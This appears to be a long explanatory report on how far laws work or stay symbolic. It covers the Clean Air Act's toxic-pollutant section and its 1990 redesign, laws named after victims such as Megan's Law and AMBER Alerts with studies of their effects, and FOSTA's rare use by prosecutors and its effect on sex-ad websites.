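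The case is stronger for 1977, when Congress revised the Act. By then members knew that many common air pollutants had no clear safe threshold, and a House report called the idea of one "a necessary myth" for setting standards. Congress kept the requirement for an ample margin of safety. It also told the EPA to decide within one or two years whether four more kinds of pollutant were hazardous, but the agency listed and regulated none of them on time.

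### The case for demanding too much

Giovinazzo, in *Defending Overstatement* (2006), argues that Congress knowingly set an impossible requirement in the Clean Air Act and had good reason to. The benefits of clean air are spread across the public, while the costs fall mostly on a few powerful industries, which keep pressuring the EPA long after the law has passed. If the law allowed the agency to balance cost against health, those industries could keep arguing that the cost was too high and the science too uncertain. An absolute mandate makes those arguments much harder to use.

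Giovinazzo compares this to Ulysses tying himself to the mast so he could hear the sirens without swimming to them. Another comparison is with the First Amendment, under which Congress shall make no law abridging the freedom of speech. Courts allow laws against fraud and libel, but the absolute wording makes restrictions harder to justify.

The courts have often enforced the Act's most demanding provisions. In 2001 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards under section 109, even though some of the pollutants have no known safe level. Giovinazzo also cites a study of a dozen environmental programmes, which found that industry and government had overestimated the cost of every one. Between 1970 and 2002, emissions of the six pollutants with national air quality standards fell by 48% while the economy grew by 164%.

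However, those six are common pollutants, such as ozone and fine particles, which section 112 did not cover. The defence is therefore strongest for section 109, a neighbouring section with similarly absolute wording. Section 109 sets a target for the outdoor air, and the states and the EPA can consider cost when they decide how to reach it. Many places have missed the target without shutting their factories. In 2002, 146 million Americans lived in areas that failed at least one of the standards. Section 112's limits applied directly to each plant, so a strict limit was much more likely to force a closure.

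Giovinazzo argues that absolute wording works when it creates a duty to act and leaves the agency some freedom over how. Section 112 did nearly the opposite. The EPA could choose not to list a substance, but once it listed one, it had little freedom over how to regulate it. By contrast, the EPA must review its section 109 standards every five years.

Citizens used their right to sue to make the EPA act. The EPA listed asbestos, beryllium and mercury in 1971, but issued final standards in 1973 only after the Environmental Defense Fund obtained a court order. Court orders also forced it to propose limits on arsenic and radioactive pollutants. Graham credits citizens' suits with much of the progress made under the section, and wanted to keep them.

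But the lawsuits mainly enforced deadlines that applied once the EPA had listed a pollutant, so each successful suit gave the agency another reason not to list. After environmentalists sued over its slow progress on benzene, which it had listed in 1977, some staff felt that the agency "got burned on benzene". The EPA began to publish notices of "intent to regulate" instead of formally listing pollutants. Congress's auditors found that the court orders had also delayed work on other pollutants. Under one court order, the EPA proposed limits on radioactive pollutants before it had estimated the cancer risk, and later withdrew them because it judged the risk too small.

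### The 1990 amendments

Congress replaced the section in 1990, after twenty years in which the old version may or may not have held up a better one.

| | Section 112 before 1990 | After the 1990 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the pollutants | The EPA, with no general deadline | Congress named 189, and the EPA can add or remove some |
| Basis of the limits | Health, with an ample margin of safety | What well-controlled plants achieve, followed by a check on the remaining health risk |
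| Place of cost | Not mentioned | The EPA considers it when deciding whether to go beyond a minimum level of control |
| How the EPA set limits | One pollutant at a time | One type of industrial source at a time |
| Time allowed | About a year from listing | In stages, from 1992 to 2000 |

The minimum level of control is based on what the industry's best performers already achieve. In a category with 30 or more existing sources, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%, or by the best five in a smaller category. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source. A company would struggle to call such a limit impossible when some of its competitors already meet it. Citizens can still sue if the EPA misses its schedule.

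Wichers and colleagues warned in 1992 that the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one. The EPA missed many deadlines, but by the mid-2000s it had issued standards for well over a hundred types of industrial source. The agency estimates that national emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by roughly three-quarters between 1990 and 2017. The new section does not explain the whole fall. The estimate includes vehicles, which come under other rules, and another law had begun requiring companies to report their toxic releases publicly. The rise in the number of standards is better evidence that the redesign worked.

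The 1990 amendments combined a compulsory list of pollutants with a standard that companies could meet and the EPA could defend in court. Two earlier attempts suggest that both changes were needed. In 1977 Congress named particular pollutants but kept the old test for setting limits, and this had little effect. From 1976 the EPA based its limits for carcinogens on technology but still decided which substances to list. That also had little effect, partly because the agency's legal position was weak.

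Graham had recommended letting the EPA consider technology and cost, and giving it three years for each set of rules. But he had opposed writing a long list of pollutants into the statute, because Congress could not keep it up to date as the science changed. The amendments partly address this objection by letting anyone petition the EPA to add or remove a substance. He also reasonably feared that a compulsory list would distract the agency from more serious risks, but the EPA had listed only eight pollutants in the twenty years when the choice was left to it.

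Congress kept a version of the old health standard as a second stage. Within eight years of setting a technology standard, the EPA must check whether the remaining emissions of a carcinogen expose anyone to a lifetime cancer risk of more than one in a million. If they do, it must issue a further standard that protects health with an ample margin of safety. Mank objected that this was essentially the approach that had already failed. But this time the technology standard would stay in force if the EPA delayed the health standard.

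## Laws named after victims: Megan's Law, AMBER Alerts and others

Many American laws are named after a person who suffered the harm that legislators want to prevent. Megan's Law, which requires states to tell the public where convicted sex offenders live, is named after Megan Kanka, a seven-year-old from New Jersey. A neighbour with two earlier convictions for sexual assault murdered her in 1994.

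Laws named after victims differ in their practical effects, although critics often treat them as symbolic almost by definition. The sociologist David Garland called them "retaliatory legislation", passed for "public display and political advantage". Some of these laws have funded years of medical care, while others began with no funding. Megan's Law has changed many people's lives, but the best evidence suggests that it has not made released offenders less likely to reoffend.

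### Why Congress names laws after victims

In *What's in a Name?*, Fanarraga (2020) tested the critics' view on 47 federal laws passed between 1990 and 2019. Each law was named after someone who had suffered a harm, and each aimed to prevent that harm in future. These criteria excluded laws naming post offices or awarding Congressional medals, as well as a defence bill named after Senator John McCain. The harm did not have to be a crime. One law, for example, is named after Danny Keysar, a 16-month-old who died when a portable crib collapsed at his childcare centre. The crib had been recalled five years earlier, but nobody at the centre knew.

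Fanarraga considered three explanations for such laws. Legislators may want to honour the victim, usually because the family has campaigned for change. They may be using a well-known case to pass something they already wanted, which Fanarraga calls an exploitative strategy. Or they may be making the kind of empty gesture Edelman described, passing a law they do not expect to work in order to calm the public.

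To choose between these, Fanarraga searched news coverage for signs that victims or their relatives had campaigned, and read each law to see what it did. The congressional website showed who had sponsored each bill, how long it took to pass, and whether anyone had introduced a similar bill without the victim's name earlier.

Victims or their relatives had campaigned for legislation in 45 of 63 cases (some laws are named after several people), as victims of sexual deepfakes and parents of chatbot users have since done for AI laws. But 26 of the 47 named laws had started as bills with the same or very similar content and no victim's name, and those bills had failed, in some cases four or five times.

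Three of the original bills were older than the harm itself:

- A congressman introduced a bill to regulate online pharmacies in August 1999. Ryan Haight, the 18-year-old whose name is on the law that passed in 2008, died in 2001 after buying Vicodin over the internet.
- Republicans introduced six bills, beginning in 1999, to make harming a fetus during a violent federal crime a separate offence. Laci Peterson, who was eight months pregnant, disappeared in December 2002. In May 2003 sponsors reintroduced the bill with her name and that of her unborn son, Conner, and it became law 11 months later.
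- A bill for a trial of pepper spray in federal prisons appeared about four years before an inmate killed the prison officer Eric Williams in 2013. The law named after Williams skipped the trial and required prisons to issue the spray.

Laws named after victims took longer to introduce and pass than Fanarraga had expected. On average, nearly five years passed between the harm and the first bill that used the victim's name. Megan Kanka's name was in a bill 13 days after her death, but that was unusual. Once introduced, the bills that passed took an average of 286 days to become law, compared with 213 days for all laws in roughly the same period.

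Fanarraga concludes that most of these laws advanced existing agendas. A legislator who has introduced a bill several times presumably wants what is in it, so "empty symbol" is a poor description. The laws' content supports this reading, since fourteen created crimes or increased punishments and none provided for rehabilitating offenders. Republicans, who often campaigned on tougher sentencing in those years, were the main sponsors of 31 of the 47, though they sponsored only about 41% of all laws.

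The study is less convincing as evidence that a name helps a bill pass. It covers only named bills that became law, so any earlier unnamed version must have failed. Measuring the effect of a name would also require counting the named bills that failed and the unnamed ones that passed on a later attempt. Several bills with Ryan Haight's name, for example, failed before one passed. The comparison of speed is also rough, because the average for all laws includes minor ones that hardly anyone opposes, such as those naming post offices.

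Fanarraga thinks the five-year gap arises because legislators go back through old cases to find a suitable victim, but in some cases a family may have needed years of campaigning to find a sponsor. The word "exploitative" suggests that the legislator and the family wanted different things, but often they may have wanted the same law.

Some of the laws do look like gestures. The Joshua Omvig Veterans Suicide Prevention Act of 2007 required the government to develop a comprehensive programme to reduce suicide among veterans, but authorised no money for it. Fanarraga interprets the unfunded law as a message to voters that something was being done. The missing money shows a weak design, but it doesn't prove that nothing happened, because the responsible department could still pay for such work from its general budget.

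The Caroline Pryce Walker Conquer Childhood Cancer Act of 2008, named after a congresswoman's daughter who died at nine, went a step further by authorising spending on research. In the United States, though, an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must supply the money through a separate appropriation. The Act passed without opposition but received no money in 2008 or 2009, and less than its supporters had expected in 2010.

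### Does a victim's name win public support?

*The power of victim narrative* (Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people read a proposed bill and voted on it. In the first two, some participants read only the legal text, while others also read a victim's name and story. *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* (Petrova, 2026) describes the bills and the votes.

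In the first experiment, 112 students read a bill restricting solitary confinement in juvenile detention. About three-quarters of those who read only the bill supported it. Support was unanimous among those who also read about Rosemary, a teenager who killed herself after six weeks in solitary. Some opponents had thought the bill promoted solitary confinement, a mistake that nobody made after reading the story. So part of the extra support came from people understanding the bill better, and that part gives little reason for concern.

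The second experiment used a bill requiring people on parole to wear drug and alcohol monitors. Among 194 adults recruited online, about 60% of those who read the plain version supported the bill, compared with nearly 80% of those who read that it was a response to a teenager's death in a crash caused by an intoxicated driver. Tennessee has such a law, Amelia's Law, but ScienceBlog reports that the departments responsible for it did not have the monitors.

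The third experiment, with 365 students, tested the effects of the name and the story separately. The story raised support substantially, while the name alone raised it slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance.

It is less clear why the story works. In the second experiment, sympathy appeared to account for the extra support. In the third, the story again made people more sympathetic, but their sympathy did not explain their votes. The press release from Reed's university, UTEP, *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), calls sympathy a key factor, which is a stronger claim than the third experiment supports. The bills were also already fairly popular, and a story might do less for a bill that divides the parties.

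In *Driving Public Support*, a larger survey, Socia (2022) asked 1,000 American adults about a proposed law with heavy penalties for using a hand-held phone while driving. Some read about an unnamed law prompted by recent accidents, and others read about Latisha's Law, Trisha's Law, DeShawn's Law or Shawn's Law. The odds of strong support were about 1.6 times as high for a named law, and people who read about one favoured somewhat harsher punishments. But every named version also included the story of the victim, whom a driver checking email had hit and killed on the sidewalk. Socia acknowledges that the story may have influenced the results, and Reed and colleagues' third experiment suggests that it accounted for most of the effect.

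The effect also depended on the victim. Strong support was clearly higher for laws named after a Black woman, girl or boy, but not for those named after white victims. Socia had expected the opposite because legislators have mostly chosen white victims, who make up 47 of the 63 people in Fanarraga's sample. The survey took place in August 2020, during nationwide protests about the treatment of Black Americans, so the pattern may not have lasted.

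*Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?* (Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan, 2022) reports an experiment that varied only a law's title and included no story. Each of the 524 participants read about a law titled with an acronym, a victim's name, a sponsor's name or a plain description. Right-leaning participants rated a conservative law about nine out of ten when its title was an acronym and about six when it was a victim's name. Titles made no difference to left-leaning participants' opinions, or to anyone's opinion of the liberal and non-partisan laws. Acronyms were also easier to remember than plain descriptions.

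A victim's name alone therefore seems to add little public support for a bill, and can add less than a catchy acronym. In 2019 South Carolina's state senators banned themselves from naming bills after people or animals, to keep emotion out of policymaking. The ban may have little effect, because sponsors can still tell the victim's story in speeches and interviews.

None of these experiments tested legislators, who may respond to a name differently. Sponsors can present a vote against Megan's Law as a vote against Megan, which makes support the safe position for a member with doubts about the details. But a sympathetic name doesn't guarantee a majority. Oklahoma legislators have proposed the Bobbi White Act, named after a teacher killed by a distracted driver, in several sessions since 2017, but it had not passed the state senate when Socia wrote.

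### AMBER Alerts

AMBER Alerts began in 1996 as a local project in Texas, after nine-year-old Amber Hagerman was abducted while riding her bicycle and found dead four days later. A resident suggested that radio stations broadcast news of abductions so that listeners could look out for the child. All 50 states now have such a system, and the alerts also appear on phones and road signs. Congress has supported these systems in laws that carry the AMBER name. The Justice Department recommends an alert only when the police believe that a child has been abducted and is in imminent danger of serious injury or death, and when they have enough information for the public to act on.

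Timothy Griffin, a criminologist who has studied AMBER Alerts for nearly two decades, calls them "crime control theater", meaning a popular measure that appears to control crime but does not. Such measures usually come with a simple story about an obvious villain and an innocent victim. Unlike a dead law, they can involve a lot of activity by officials.

*Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes* (Griffin, 2010) looked at 333 cases publicised as successes. If the alerts often saved lives, many of the children in these cases should have been in obvious danger. Few were, and most cases involved relatively harmless abductors and unthreatening circumstances.

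*Amber Alert Effectiveness Reexamined* (Griffin, Williams and Kadleck, 2022) used news reports to trace the outcomes of 472 alerts issued between 2012 and 2015, because celebrated successes alone cannot show how alerts perform in general. The best predictor of the outcome was the abductor's relationship to the child. The study also compared children recovered because of an alert with children who came home safely without its help. The two groups were similar on everything the study could measure, which suggests that most of the children recovered because of an alert had not been in great danger either.

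The programme's supporters point to the number of children recovered. The Office of Justice Programs' *AMBER Alert* page puts the total at 1,312 by the end of 2025, including at least 252 recovered through alerts sent to phones. *Alert to Rescue* (2026), by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that distributes the alerts, reports that all but two of the 138 alerts in 2025 ended with a recovery, and that 36 of the recoveries were a direct result of the alert.

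The second figure is the better measure of the alerts' effect. About three-quarters of the alerts did not bring the child back, but nearly all of those children were recovered anyway. The success rate was similar in 2023, when 49 of 185 alerts (about 26%) led directly to a recovery, according to NBC Connecticut. In 11 of those 49 cases, the abductor released the child after hearing the alert.

In one of the centre's examples, from February 2026, a security guard at a convenience store in Arizona recognised a two-year-old girl from an alert, and a group of furniture movers blocked the abductor's truck with their vans until the police came. The abductor was a homeless woman to whom the girl's parents had given a place to stay. Nobody can know what would have happened to the girl without the alert, and the same is true of most recoveries.

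John Bischoff, a vice-president of the centre, objects that Griffin's studies have the benefit of hindsight. When a child disappears, the police have to decide whether to issue an alert before they know how dangerous the abductor is. This is a good reason to issue alerts in doubtful cases, but it doesn't show that they save many lives. Alerts are also often slow. FBI research found that 74% of abducted children who are murdered die within three hours, and about 60% of the 2023 alerts whose delay is known took longer than that to go out.

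AMBER Alerts help bring a child home in about one case in four, but the evidence that they often prevent murders, which was the reason for creating them, is weak. Parents commit most of the abductions. In 2024 fathers were responsible for nearly 33% and mothers for nearly 27%, while strangers accounted for about 5%, according to IAED Journal's *AMBER Alert Program Turns 30*. Returning a child whom one parent has taken from the other is still a real benefit, and a parent can be dangerous too. The law has practical results, so it isn't merely symbolic, but its reputation is based on a kind of rescue that rarely happens.

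*Fear, Hype, and Stereotypes* argues that this reputation does harm because parents come to believe that the government has child abduction under control. That would be an example of what Edelman called quiescence, but many families have protested when the police refused to issue an alert. In October 2023, Wisconsin officials denied a request for an alert for five-year-old Prince McCree because they knew too little about a suspect, and he was found dead the next day. The same year, Texas passed a law that lets the police request an alert before confirming that a case meets the criteria. In these cases people wanted more alerts, which is different from wanting a better way to protect children.

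AMBER Alerts also give families recognition, much as Gusfield argued Prohibition did for temperance voters. Gaétane Borders, who runs an organisation for missing children of colour, told NBC Connecticut that for most families an alert is "the greatest symbolic way for the nation to show that they care". Families of missing Black children are less likely to get one, because police disproportionately classify these children as runaways, who do not qualify.

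### Registering sex offenders and publishing their names

Two federal laws, both named after children, created the American system for tracking sex offenders. The Jacob Wetterling Act of 1994, named after an 11-year-old kidnapped in Minnesota, required states to keep registers of convicted sex offenders for the police. Two years later, Megan's Law required states to make information from the registers public, which they have done through websites, newspaper notices, and letters or visits to neighbours. People often use "Megan's Law" to mean the whole system, but registration and public notification could have quite different effects.

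Agan and Prescott (2021), in *Offenders and SORN Laws*, set out how each could affect someone who is considering an offence. (SORN stands for sex offender registration and notification.) Their model has four quantities:

| What a potential offender weighs | Effect of police registration | Effect of public notification |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishment | Rises for registered offenders, because the police know where they live | Rises near a registered offender's home, but may fall for others if people watch only those on the register |
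| Severity of punishment | Rises for people not yet registered, who would have to register if convicted | Rises further, because a conviction would bring public shame |
| Difficulty of committing the offence | Little direct change | Rises if neighbours take precautions |
| Value of a law-abiding life | Falls somewhat for registered offenders, who must keep reporting to the police | Falls further if they lose work, housing and friends |

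The last row shows why notification could backfire. An offender who has lost a job and a home because of the register has less to lose by going back to prison.

*Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (Prescott and Rockoff, 2011) estimated the effects of registration and notification separately, using monthly reports of sex offences in 15 states that had introduced the laws at different times. Legislatures often toughen laws because crime is rising, which makes it hard to isolate a law's effect on crime. The problem was smaller here because many states had acted with the haste that critics dislike in victim-named laws, after one or two terrible cases or to meet a federal deadline, and because sex offence rates were falling during the 1990s.

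The researchers also used the size of the registers to separate the laws' effect on registered people from their effect on everyone else. Michigan's register covered only people convicted or released after the law took effect, so it began empty. Massachusetts included people convicted since 1981 and started with nearly 8,000. While a register is empty, any change in crime must come from people who are not on it. If the effect changes as the register grows, the change probably comes from the people listed.

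Registration reduced reported sex offences, mainly those against people the offender knew, such as friends, acquaintances and neighbours. Attacks by strangers did not change, so offenders do not seem to have moved on to more distant victims. This fits the idea that registration works by helping the police keep track of local offenders.

Notification was meant to prevent reoffending, but its effects were mixed. Reported offences fell when a state introduced it, whatever the size of the register, probably because fear of public exposure deterred people who had no conviction. The fall was smaller where more offenders were registered, which suggests that notification made them more likely to reoffend. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the study, adding notification to registration slightly increased the total number of reported sex crimes in an average state.

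The finding about reoffending is indirect, because Prescott and Rockoff inferred it from the size of the registers and did not follow individual offenders. All their figures also depend on victims reporting crimes. A victim related to the offender might be less willing to go to the police if a conviction would put the family's address on a public list, so some of the apparent deterrence could be a drop in reporting.

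Other studies have followed offenders after release. Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, pooled 18 of them, covering 474,640 people who had been in prison, and found that the policies had no effect on reoffending. Agan and Prescott reviewed dozens of papers and reached much the same conclusion, except for some tentative evidence that registration without notification reduces reoffending. No American jurisdiction now uses registration alone. Lobanov-Rostovsky, in *Sex Offender Management Strategies*, a chapter published by the Justice Department, calls the findings mixed because some studies did find benefits, but the larger and more recent reviews deserve more weight.

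The results are disappointing partly because people with earlier convictions commit only a small share of sex offences. Even a law that stopped all of them from reoffending would not prevent most sex offences. Agan and Prescott add that a public register may distract parents from people not on it, including relatives, neighbours and coaches.

Megan's Law has a large effect on conduct, so it is not symbolic in the sense used here. Offenders must report regularly and can be prosecuted if they don't, the authorities publish their details, and employers and landlords act on what they read. In Fernández Blanco's terms, the law has efficacy but little effectiveness. "Crime control theater" describes public notification more accurately than "symbolic law" does.

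### Named laws that paid for something

Some laws named after victims have had better, or at least more tangible, results. The Brady Act of 1993, named after the presidential press secretary shot in 1981, required background checks and a waiting period for handgun buyers. Fanarraga cites a study that linked the Act to fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 and over but found no reduction in murders or in suicides overall.

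The first law in Fanarraga's sample, the Ryan White CARE Act, concerned HIV care rather than crime. Ryan White, a teenager from Indiana, caught HIV from a blood transfusion, and his school expelled him for having it. His mother's fight to get him readmitted made him famous and did much to reduce prejudice against people with AIDS. Senators introduced the bill in March 1990, White died in April at the age of 18, and the bill became law in August. It gave states money to treat and support people with HIV and their families. Like the childhood cancer act, it depended on later appropriations, but in this case Congress supplied them and renewed the programme several times.

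James Zadroga was a New York police detective who worked in the ruins of the World Trade Center after the September 2001 attacks and died of respiratory failure at 34. The Act named after him, passed in 2010, provided health care and compensation for people made ill by the attacks and their aftermath. Congress wrote the funding into the Act, so the money did not depend on each year's budget. In 2019, a law also named after Ray Pfeifer and Luis Alvarez made the compensation fund permanent.

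The childhood cancer act passed without opposition but at first received no money. The Zadroga Act took 697 days to get through Congress, longer than any of the other 46 laws.

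## FOSTA: a sex-trafficking law that prosecutors hardly used

Officials use Megan's Law and the AMBER Alert system constantly, but prosecutors have hardly used the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The act made it a federal crime to run a website in order to promote prostitution. The House passed it by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, and it became law on 11 April 2018. By March 2021, federal prosecutors had charged at least two people with the new crime, and a judge had acquitted one of them on that charge.

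Some websites closed or dropped services before prosecutors could have charged anyone under FOSTA. Those changes matter as much as the law's short record of prosecutions, which critics often cite as evidence that the law was for show.

### What Congress changed

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from most legal claims over what their users post. Someone libelled on an online forum can usually sue only the person who wrote the post, whereas someone libelled in a letter to a newspaper can also sue the newspaper that printed it. Section 230 also blocks many prosecutions under state law, but it has never applied to federal criminal law. Survivors of sex trafficking sued publishers of online classified ads for allegedly helping their traffickers avoid detection. Those suits failed because of Section 230, according to the D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal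 appeals court in Washington.

FOSTA removed part of this protection. Survivors can now sue a website under federal trafficking law if the website's own conduct amounts to the crime of sex trafficking. States can prosecute a website for conduct that would break either the federal trafficking law or FOSTA's new ban on promoting prostitution.

That ban is section 2421A of the federal criminal code. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Promotion or facilitation of prostitution and reckless disregard of sex trafficking*, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant:

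- owned, managed or operated an "interactive computer service", such as a website, or tried or conspired to do so;
- did this through interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy to show for anything on the internet;
- intended to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person.

The maximum sentence is ten years, or 25 years for an "aggravated" offence, meaning that the operator also promoted the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregarded the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Victims of an aggravated offence can sue for damages. If the offence involved reckless disregard of trafficking, the court must also order the offender to compensate them.

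Despite FOSTA's name, a website operator can commit the basic offence without any trafficking taking place. Sex trafficking means causing an adult to sell sex through force, fraud or coercion, or causing anyone under 18 to sell sex by any means. Prostitution between consenting adults is not trafficking, although it is illegal everywhere in the US except some Nevada counties. A practical reason for targeting prostitution is that it is easier to prove that an operator meant to help people sell sex than that they knew about trafficking. Justice Department officials say that ads for sex rarely if ever reveal that the person in them is a victim, so an operator can plausibly claim not to have known.

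Supporters promised that FOSTA would give police and prosecutors the tools to go after such websites, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). This was a real change for state prosecutors and survivors, whose cases Section 230 had obstructed. But Section 230 had never protected websites from federal prosecution. Federal prosecutors had convicted the operator of a prostitution website years earlier, and they filed their main case against Backpage, the largest site for sex ads, in March 2018, before FOSTA became law.

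### Eleven cases against website operators

FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to report on the compensation victims had received. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) also lists the federal criminal cases brought from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled websites for buying and selling sex in person.

| Website | Case began | Main charges |
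|---|---|---|
| myredbook.com | June 2014 | Racketeering, money laundering |
| rentboy.com | August 2015 | Racketeering, money laundering |
| backpage.com (three cases) | March and April 2018 | Racketeering, money laundering |
| flawlessescorts.com | July 2018 | Money laundering |
| supermatchescort.com | November 2018 | Racketeering |
| wehavefuntimes.com | March 2019 | Racketeering, child sex trafficking, child pornography |
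| independentgirls.com | May 2019 | Racketeering, sex trafficking, sexual exploitation of children |
| vipescorts.com | February 2020 | Money laundering |
| cityxguide.com | June 2020 | FOSTA's aggravated offence, racketeering, money laundering |

That makes 11 cases, of which six began after FOSTA was in force. Only the last of them used it.

GAO gives its total as "at least" 11 because the Justice Department's databases cannot be searched for this kind of case. Its staff worked from a department list and press releases, and emailed all 94 federal prosecutors' offices. They left out dark web sites, which people can reach only with special software, and sites that mainly offered pornography.

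"Racketeering" here means violating the Travel Act of 1961, which forbids using interstate travel or communications to promote certain illegal businesses. In the Backpage case, prosecutors argued that the company's executives had violated the act because Backpage used the internet to promote a business that broke Arizona's laws against prostitution. If so, the profits were the proceeds of a crime, and moving them between accounts could be money laundering. Prosecutors can bring these charges without FOSTA and without proving that anyone was a trafficking victim.

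### The two known charges under FOSTA

The first person charged with the new crime was Ramar Palms, a trafficker in Oklahoma who used violence to keep a woman in prostitution. He was charged in June 2019. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Tulsa Man Sentenced to 235 Months in Federal Prison for Sex Trafficking*, he made her advertise on prostitution websites and paid for the ads, but kept his name off them. Nothing in that account suggests that he ran a website, so a law aimed at people who own, manage or operate one seems a poor fit. The judge acquitted Palms of the FOSTA charge before it reached the jury, which convicted him of sex trafficking and two other crimes. He was sentenced to nearly 20 years.

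Many accounts leave Palms out. Techdirt's *DOJ Finally Uses FOSTA, Over Two Years Later* treated the June 2020 CityXGuide case as the law's first use. After GAO published its report, Roll Call wrote that prosecutors had filed charges under the law only once, and Filter's *Federal Watchdog* also counted a single case. The mistake is easy to make because GAO's main text counts only aggravated offences and mentions Palms in a footnote.

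CityXGuide was the kind of case Congress had in mind. Wilhan Martono registered domain names for several of his websites on 8 April 2018, two days after the government seized Backpage and three days before FOSTA became law. Advertisers could choose from a list of "intimate activities", add nude photographs, and use Bitcoin or gift cards from shops such as Walmart to pay for a better position on the page. Users described CityXGuide as "taking over from where Backpage left off". Police and federal agents repeatedly emailed Martono that traffickers were using his websites, some of them to exploit children, but he kept the sites running.

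In June 2020 a grand jury indicted Martono on 28 counts, one under FOSTA and the rest for racketeering, conspiracy and money laundering. He asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the words "promote" and "facilitate" were too broad. The law professor Eric Goldman reports in *FOSTA Survives Constitutional Challenge* that the court disagreed, because the law applies those words specifically to people who run an online service with the intent to promote prostitution. The D.C. Circuit later upheld FOSTA in a separate challenge.

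Martono pleaded guilty in August 2021 to the aggravated FOSTA offence and to a racketeering conspiracy (Justice Department, *US v. Wilhan Martono (CityXGuide)*, 2021). It was the first guilty plea under FOSTA. On 14 November 2022 (CSE Institute, 2022), a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. He also had to forfeit more than $15 million, including over $2 million in silver bullion (U.S. Attorney's Office, *CityXGuide Owner Sentenced to 8+ Years in Prison*). Prosecutors estimated that his websites had earned him more than $21 million.

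The FOSTA charge made a difference to that sentence, because the conspiracy he admitted carries at most five years and he received 97 months. The prosecutors might have got as long a sentence by insisting on the money-laundering charges, some of which carry up to 20 years, but they would have had to prove them or persuade him to admit them.

GAO's count of two prosecutions ends in March 2021, and FOSTA required GAO to report only once, so the count is not a total for late 2026. It is a minimum even for the law's first three years, because GAO searched court records systematically only for the aggravated offence and could have missed another basic charge that attracted as little notice as the one against Palms. The count also excludes state prosecutions, which FOSTA was partly meant to make possible.

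### Why prosecutors preferred older laws

Justice Department officials gave GAO two reasons for using FOSTA so little. First, the law was new. The Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, so the new crime covers only conduct from 11 April 2018 onwards, and prosecutors had to use older laws for anything a website did before then. Second, prosecutors had succeeded with racketeering and money-laundering charges.

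Defenders of the law could fairly reply that three years was too soon to judge it. These investigations involve huge numbers of emails and financial records, often from several countries, and prosecutors have to show what a website's owner intended. Martono's guilty plea came only two months after GAO's report. The BOTS Act on ticket sales is much simpler to apply, yet its first cases came just over four years after it passed.

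This argument gets weaker with time. A prosecutor investigating a website today can examine more than eight years of conduct that FOSTA covers. The second reason doesn't depend on the law's age. If older charges are sufficient, prosecutors may keep preferring them because they know how courts interpret them.

The older charges proved less dependable than they had looked in 2021. The government's main case against Backpage's executives first ended in a mistrial. At the second trial, which ended in November 2023, the jury convicted Michael Lacey, a co-founder, on one count of money laundering, acquitted him on another and could not agree on 84 more, according to an Associated Press report in First Amendment Watch's *Commercial Speech*. The judge later found the evidence insufficient on 50 of the counts against Lacey and on 28 against two other executives, the libertarian magazine Reason reported.

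FOSTA might not have made the case easier, because prosecutors would still have had to prove that each executive intended to promote prostitution. Using older laws, they eventually convicted Backpage and some of its owners and executives, several of whom went to prison. In December 2024 the Justice Department took over more than $200 million in assets traced to Backpage's profits, and it has since invited victims to apply for compensation from that money, according to HSToday's *Dept. of Justice Announces Compensation for Human Trafficking Victims of Backpage.com*. By contrast, GAO found that by March 2021 no victim had received anything under FOSTA's compensation provisions. Only one person had sued under them, and the court dismissed the case.

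Justice Department officials told GAO that they might use FOSTA more in the future, mainly because its 25-year maximum is higher than those of the older laws. Adding it to other charges also gives prosecutors another chance at a conviction if a jury rejects the other charges. They used it this way against Martono.

A shortage of prosecutors and investigators may matter more than the choice of statute. Federal sex-trafficking cases of all kinds have been declining for about a decade, since before FOSTA passed. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Trump promised a sex-trafficking crackdown. His Justice Department hasn't delivered* (2026), found that the Justice Department charged 73 people with sex trafficking in the first half of 2026. That was about 22% fewer than in the same months of the previous three years, and the slowest pace since 2010. Former prosecutors and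 current agents blamed staff departures and the transfer of agents to immigration enforcement. The department said its own figures showed a smaller fall, but did not explain how it calculated them. Most of these cases are against individual traffickers. Cases against websites need more financial and technical expertise, and FOSTA provided no money for them.

### What happened to the websites

Two days after the Senate passed FOSTA in March 2018, Craigslist closed its American personal ads. It told users that the law could make it liable for what they did with the ads, and that it could not take that risk without endangering its other services. Vark cites the closure as an example of how strongly large companies reacted to the law. It is also the clearest case of deterrence without prosecution, because FOSTA had not yet been signed and the government did not seize Backpage until two weeks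 later.

Most of Craigslist's personal ads were not for prostitution, let alone trafficking. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* describes a wide range of companies that closed or restricted services, including some that had little or nothing to do with trafficking. A company that earns little from a service has good reason to drop it when the law is unclear, even if most of its users are doing nothing wrong.

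The effect on websites that made their money from sex ads is harder to establish. GAO relied mainly on Justice Department and FBI officials and on reports from two organisations that monitor this market, the anti-trafficking charity Polaris and the software company childsafe.ai. These sources described similar changes after April 2018. Some websites shut down or suspended their American operations. Others moved abroad, mostly to Europe, by transferring their servers and web addresses to countries where prostitution is legal. No website replaced Backpage as the national market leader, and buyers and sellers scattered.

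Some went to "hobby boards", where men who buy sex review the people who sell it. Buyers found these reviews more reliable than the ads on ordinary advertising sites, where scams had become common, perhaps because Backpage's successors could not afford staff to check the ads. Others turned to "sugar dating" websites, which match wealthy older men with younger women, or to social media and ordinary dating apps. In November 2020 GAO examined 27 websites that were still promoting commercial sex in the United States. It classed 19 as advertising sites, five as hobby boards and three as sugar dating sites.

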